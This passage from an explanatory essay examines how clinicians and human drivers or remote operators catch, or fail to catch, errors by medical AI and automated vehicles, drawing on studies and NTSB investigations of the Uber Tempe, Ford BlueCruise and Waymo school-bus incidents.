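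To use such a clue, a clinician has to notice it, know that bone density has nothing to do with pneumonia, and make the diagnosis without the model's help. Many errors leave no clue. If a model mistakes heart failure for pneumonia, its heatmap may cover the lungs, as it would for a correct diagnosis of pneumonia. Sánchez adds that most explanations are approximations calculated after the prediction, and that two methods can give contradictory explanations for the same output.

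Other studies also found little benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heatmap. The last increase could have been due to chance. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing doctors a model's reasoning did not reduce the harm from its biased answers, though the estimates are very imprecise.

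Answers with supporting citations are more likely to be right, but citations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Chanda and colleagues had three doctors judge the sources for each of 192 questions. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the doctors thought at least one source supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the rest. These rates imply that CORA gave about 24 wrong answers, about 11 of which appeared to have support.

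In 48 decisions, the doctor started out right and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they saw no source supporting CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did. These groups are small, and the study did not assign good and bad citations at random. Still, a source can easily match the disease and the drug without establishing that the answer is right.

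An explanation should therefore help most when a clinician can check it quickly and when wrong answers tend to come with visibly worse explanations. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which heatmaps seemed to help. Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan gave six breast radiologists 200 mammograms and shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the rating before deciding, they followed 36.1% of the altered ratings without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. But the heatmap session always came last, so some of the improvement may come from practice with the same images.

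### Does using AI weaken unaided skill?

Clinicians can catch fewer of a model's errors if their own skills fade. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this loss of skill at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight polyps. Once the centres had the software, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether it was used. The team compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without it in the months after.

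The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the result.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and something else may have changed between the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection after the team adjusted for age and sex. They could not adjust for differences they hadn't recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. Two three-month periods are also too short to rule out seasonal changes or to show whether a loss of skill lasts.

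Advanced adenomas matter more, and the number found per colonoscopy was 0.062 before and 0.063 after. This is somewhat reassuring, but these growths are uncommon enough that the data would also fit a rise or fall of almost half. Elsewhere, detection without AI has held steady after similar software was introduced.

Even if the decline is real, a centre could do better with the software than it did before adopting it. Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. But patients would be worse off when the software is unavailable, or when it misses a growth that the doctor would once have found.

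### Which remedies work?

An experiment by Pesapane's team gives little support for having radiologists read each case before opening the AI output. Those who read first still switched to the wrong rating in 33.9% of the altered cases, close to the 36.1% for those who saw the AI output first. Yet in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane calls reading first "the cheapest available protection" against being anchored by someone else's answer.

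Pathologists who read images before seeing the AI's output also changed some correct answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue image was above 25%, then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer 67 times, and 38 of those changes turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Time pressure did not make such changes more frequent, but made the resulting estimates less accurate. Reading first may still be worthwhile because it produces a record of disagreements, which a department can use to find where its software fails.

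A second reader helps only to the extent that the two readers make different mistakes. Taib's readers missed about 29% of the hard cancers without the tool and 61% with it. If their misses were otherwise unrelated, the chance that two readers would both miss such a cancer would be:

neither uses the tool: 0.29 × 0.29 = 8%

one uses it: 0.29 × 0.61 = 18%

both use it: 0.61 × 0.61 = 37%

Real readers tend to miss the same difficult cancers, so all three figures are probably too low. The comparison still shows why a hospital that wants an independent check should hide the software's output from one of the readers.

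A hospital could measure how many of the model's errors its staff catch by planting test cases. Airport security systems do this by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags and telling the screener afterward. A hospital could give readers old scans with known diagnoses and wrong AI outputs. To measure a catch rate near 50% to within ten percentage points, it would need about 96 such cases, or roughly ten for each reader in a department of ten. Staff would have to remove the test cases before they reached patients' records, and the extra reading would take time from real patients.

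Warnings about uncertain answers have better experimental support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a number and a traffic light based on ratings from three language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

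The trial cannot show which part of the display helped. It may also overstate how well the method works, because other models might easily spot an error that a researcher inserted but make the same mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself. In that case, the display would show a green light for a wrong answer instead of warning the doctor.

It is harder to judge whether training helps. Doctors in the 2025 trial still followed wrong advice after the 20-hour course, but the trial included no untrained doctors, who might have done worse.

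### How well can radiologists and AI work together?

The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for them to check.

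| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. Specificity was the same in both groups, so finding the extra cancers did not raise the rate of false alarms.

Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. They include cancers that screening missed, which are its silent failures, and cancers that grew too recently to be seen. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper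 limit is an 18% increase, within the 20% that the trial's plan allowed, so the AI method passed. The confidence interval includes 1, so the trial does not establish that interval cancers fell.

The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. Fewer were invasive (75 compared with 89), fewer were large (38 compared with 48) and fewer were of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59). Gommers and colleagues report these counts without a formal statistical test.

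The sensitivities follow from the first two rows of the table, apart from rounding:

with AI: 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

standard: 5.0 ÷ (5.0 + 1.76) = 74.0%

Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, which accounts for most of the improvement, since interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the extra cancers would therefore not have appeared within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

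The design avoids some weaknesses of the experiments above. A radiologist can check a marked area by looking at it, and the riskiest mammograms still get two readers. But when the AI gives a low score to a mammogram that shows cancer, only one radiologist reads it, and no mark draws attention to the cancer. Taib's results suggest that radiologists may miss more of these cancers than they would without AI. In MASAI, gains elsewhere at least roughly offset any such losses. The trial tested one AI system in one country's screening programme, and it can't separate the effect of the marks from that of the risk scores.

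### What can't laboratory studies show?

The laboratory experiments can show that wrong outputs mislead clinicians, but not how often this happens in hospitals. Most of the experiments included far more errors than hospitals would tolerate.

| Experiment | Clinicians | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 | 12 of 40 |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 | 3 of 6 from a biased model |
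| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 44, half of whom received errors | 3 of 6 |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 | 28 of 60 |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 | About 1 in 8, not planted |

Frequent errors in an experiment could bias its results in either direction. Clinicians who notice several mistakes may become suspicious, so they might follow a larger share of wrong outputs from software that rarely errs. Suppose a hospital's software is wrong for 20 of 1,000 patients. If clinicians follow a third of the wrong outputs, as in Pesapane's experiment, about 7 patients are affected. If rarer errors make clinicians more trusting and they follow two-thirds, about 13 are affected. Both figures are far below the 100 patients who would be affected if the software had a laboratory error rate of 30% and clinicians followed a third of its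 wrong outputs.

The share of patients with the disease also affects how many cases clinicians miss. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted mammograms with known diagnoses into radiologists' ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with only 12% in a test session where half of the images showed cancer. Experiments with a high share of cancers may therefore overstate how well radiologists perform without AI in practice, which would understate the benefit of AI.

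Participants in these experiments also know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong, so they may take less care than they would in a clinic. They may also take more, because researchers are watching and no other patients are waiting. A doctor treating a real patient can order another test, ask a colleague or change the treatment the next day. Most written cases end with a single answer, so the researchers count errors that a doctor might have corrected later.

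## Do drivers and remote staff catch the car's errors?

Unlike a clinician, who can usually wait for a second opinion, a driver has to act at once. At 70 mph, a car travels about 63 metres in the two seconds a driver might take to respond to a stopped truck, and then needs about 70 more to stop under firm braking.

### How long does a driver need?

In most experiments on this question, volunteers sit in a simulator while software drives, until an alert signals that they should take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found a mean take-over time of 2.7 seconds, with averages in individual tests ranging from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People were slower if they were holding a device or looking away from the road. They were faster if the alert used sound or vibration than if it was only visual or absent.

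Some drivers also take much longer than average to resume control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked drivers to take over when nothing was wrong, and the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Many could have been faster in an emergency, but a designer who allows only as much time as the average driver needs will leave some people too little.

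Drivers have to notice a silent failure before they can respond to it. Mole and colleagues studied simulated steering faults and found that drivers responded later to gentle faults, although these also left more time before the car crossed the lane edge. The team's model of these responses predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

People find it harder to notice hazards as an uneventful trip goes on. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) had volunteers watch for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive in an automated car. By the end, the volunteers detected about 30% fewer hazards than at the start and reacted more slowly. This fits Bainbridge's argument that people are poor at watching automation that rarely requires them to act.

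### What happened in Tempe?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's log to reconstruct how the software classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
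|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
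| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her early enough, and the system reported no faults. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it never identified that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed the car to wait one second before any hard braking, because they worried that false alarms would make it brake violently for no reason. The driver got no alert when this delay began. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the software was designed to slow the car gently and sound an alert. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

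The test driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance down began about six seconds before impact and lasted five. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react in time to prevent the crash.

About 19 minutes earlier, the same driver had taken control three seconds after the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging. One driver's responses prove little, but they illustrate the difference between a failure that comes with an alert and one that the driver has to notice without one.

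### Which safeguards had Uber removed?

The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had trained her for three weeks, and she had driven the route 73 times in automated mode. Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. So many uneventful trips would have given a driver little reason to expect trouble.

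The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the others. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

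Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to a single driver with a tablet, which let it run more cars. A second person might have seen the pedestrian, or at least noticed that the driver was using a phone.

A camera also filmed the driver, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 drivers breaking the phone rule. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's videos before the crash.

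Uber later put the second person back in the car and added live monitoring of drivers' attention. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and changed the software to keep a record of an object's earlier positions. In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

### Do ordinary drivers do better?

Ford's BlueCruise is a supervised driving system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. In early 2024, Ford cars using it hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found no sign that the drivers or their cars braked or steered away before impact.

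In both cases, another car had swerved around the stopped vehicle moments earlier, and the Ford behind kept going at more than 70 mph. Ford had designed its cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car. Both Fords had emergency braking switched on, but Ford told investigators it would not expect such systems to reach the confidence level needed to brake in these conditions. Ford's engineers could have predicted the failure, but the owner's manual did not mention the cruise control's limit, so a driver who had read it could not have.

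The San Antonio driver was following navigation directions to a charging station. He spent four of the last five seconds looking at the central screen, in glances of 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. He looked at the road for 0.4 seconds after each of the first two glances and for 0.2 seconds after the third. At almost 75 mph, the car covered about 53 metres during the longest glance at the screen.

The Philadelphia driver had been drinking, was probably using her phone, and was travelling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, so this crash is weaker evidence about how a sober, careful driver would respond.

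### How common are such crashes?

Ford says that drivers have covered one billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise (Dnistran, *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*). At the average US death rate in Kalra and Paddock's report, human driving over that distance would result in about 11 deaths. But hands-free BlueCruise works only on highways with entrance and exit ramps, which are safer than the average road, and nobody has a complete count of deaths with the system on.

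The count is incomplete partly because manufacturers may not learn of a crash. Ford found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when staff read the driver's post on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash from an NTSB inquiry. Ford's cars send the company some driving data, but the NTSB found that these data do not include whether the airbags have deployed.

Other systems also have trouble with stopped vehicles. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) describes a federal investigation of driver-assistance software. The five crashes, all into stopped vehicles, also injured 11 people.

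A crash with a system switched on isn't always the system's fault. In a fatal crash in Texas, the NTSB found that a Tesla driver had overridden the automation by pressing the accelerator all the way down before the car hit a house (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*).

### Do cameras that watch the driver help?

Older supervised systems check attention by measuring whether the driver is turning the wheel slightly. A camera gives more direct evidence because it can track where the driver is looking. The NTSB considers Ford's use of both methods better than steering checks alone, but the camera system rated the San Antonio driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds before the crash.

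Ford's system alerted drivers only after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 of every 5 seconds, or 96% of the time, without an alert.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has stricter requirements for its top ratings. The car must warn drivers after they look away for three seconds, or for a total of ten seconds within any 30. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, so a system that met this standard would probably have warned him more often. But Ford's system had alerted him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and he went back to looking at the screen.

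In the last five seconds before the Philadelphia crash, the camera system recorded that the driver was facing the windshield, but a still image showed her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators tested the system with someone looking at a phone held in that position, it classified the person as watching the road.

Even accurate eye tracking can't show that a driver understands the need to act. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested this on a track in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. Volunteers supervised a very reliable automated car for 30 minutes. Then the car ahead pulled out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a large bag, much as in the two Ford crashes. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told some of them about the system's limits. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers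 crashed while looking straight at the object.

These results suggest that cameras can reduce one cause of crashes, drivers looking away, but do less about drivers who see a hazard and expect the car to handle it. NTSB has asked US regulators to require systems that detect repeated short glances away from the road and phones held in front of the driver. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new vehicles since July 2026. According to CBT News, NTSB's board concluded that the two fatal crashes would still have happened with an updated version of BlueCruise.

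### Why did a Waymo car stop for a school bus and then pass it?

The person who might catch a driverless car's error may be in another state. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus was picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty oncoming Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus on the bus's side of the road.

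The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed the bus from the same direction. A worker in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB counted six vehicles that passed the bus, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles.

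This failure differs from the software fault behind Waymo's recall, in which cars moved off without needing anyone's advice. Here the car correctly stopped and requested advice, but the worker's answer removed that safeguard. Once the software received a clear answer, it treated the question as resolved, and nothing prompted anyone to check again.

The NTSB has not yet explained the worker's mistake. The picture may have been poor, or other cars driving past may have suggested that the bus was not loading. The question also combined two others, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A worker would have answered "No" whether they mistook the bus for another kind of vehicle or recognised it but thought its signals were off.

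NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* still lists the case as open, and the agency has not determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

One wrong answer doesn't show how often remote workers are wrong. They may have correctly told many other cars to wait for a school bus, and those cases would not have led to an investigation. Outsiders could judge the workers fairly only if Waymo published how many such questions it receives and how many the workers answer incorrectly.

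### What can a remote worker catch?

Remote workers usually see a situation only when the car sends them a question about it, and even then they are limited by what the cameras show, the delay in the connection and the wording of the question.

Some hazards develop too quickly for remote staff to help. In the Santa Monica collision, eleven days after the Austin incident, a nine-year-old ran out between stopped vehicles into the path of a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the car braked by itself but still hit the child, who had minor injuries. After the collision, the remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

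Many cars can also need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped in the road at some junctions. Waymo said a few days later that its cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

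A simple example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 12 workers are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds. Together they can answer 24 requests a minute, which may be plenty on an ordinary day. If 300 cars reach dark junctions in the same minute, the last one waits:

300 × 30 seconds ÷ 12 = 750 seconds, or 12.5 minutes

The stopped cars were a visible failure, unlike the one in Austin. But a long queue could also cause silent failures if workers hurry and answer wrongly. Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but people will also check fewer of the software's decisions.

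The public knows little about how busy these workers usually are. School Bus Fleet reports that a US Senate investigation has raised concerns about how companies use them.

### Would a second confirmation help?

Suppose cars send remote workers 1,000 questions about whether a school bus is loading or unloading, and in 950 cases it is. If workers wrongly answer "No" in 2% of those cases, 19 cars will drive past. A company could require two workers to agree before a car moves. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.04% of cases, or fewer than one of the 950. But if half of the mistakes come from a poor picture that would mislead anyone, about 10 cars will still drive past.

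The second worker should therefore have different evidence where possible, such as another camera angle or a few more seconds of video, and should not see the first answer. Asking separately about the vehicle and its lights would remove the ambiguity in the Austin prompt. A company could also plant test cases in the workers' queue, as a hospital could for its radiologists.

A stricter default could prevent more of these errors. If the software detects what may be an active school bus, it could keep the car still until the stop arms fold back or the bus drives away, even if a single worker answers "No". There is a good case for treating the two answers differently, because a wrong "No" could kill a child and a wrong "Yes" only causes a short wait.

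But the rule would also hold up cars in the 50 cases where the bus is not loading or unloading, and a bus may stay parked for hours. The company could send those cases to a second worker or a supervisor after a minute or two. It would still need a quick way to clear the road for an ambulance.

Stricter defaults have drawbacks in supervised cars too. If Ford's cruise control braked for every possible stationary object at 75 mph, it would sometimes brake hard for a bridge, and the car behind might hit the Ford. Ford could instead limit the system to speeds at which its sensors can reliably identify a stopped car.

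### Why does a lower speed help so much?

The distance a car covers while its driver is responding rises in proportion to speed, but the braking distance rises with the square of speed. With a two-second response and the same firm braking as before (7 metres per second squared):

at 70 mph: 63 + 70 = 133 metres

at 45 mph: 40 + 29 = 69 metres

at 25 mph: 22 + 9 = 31 metres

After the Tempe crash, Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Such limits give both the software and the driver a better chance to recover from an error, even one that nobody anticipated.

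Ford restricts hands-free driving with BlueCruise to mapped highways, which NTSB praised. But the version involved in the crashes allowed hands-free driving in work zones as long as the lanes stayed open and wide enough, and drivers could switch off emergency braking while using the system. They could also use BlueCruise with their hands on the wheel at up to 113 mph on most roads with suitable lane markings. NTSB recommended that Ford keep emergency braking on and limit how far drivers can exceed the speed limit when BlueCruise is in use.

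Restricting a system's operating conditions makes it less useful, and may not make the road safer if people drive those miles worse than the software would. If Waymo had kept its cars away from Austin's schools at pick-up time, as the school district asked, one fewer vehicle would have passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, but the first four drivers would probably still have passed it.
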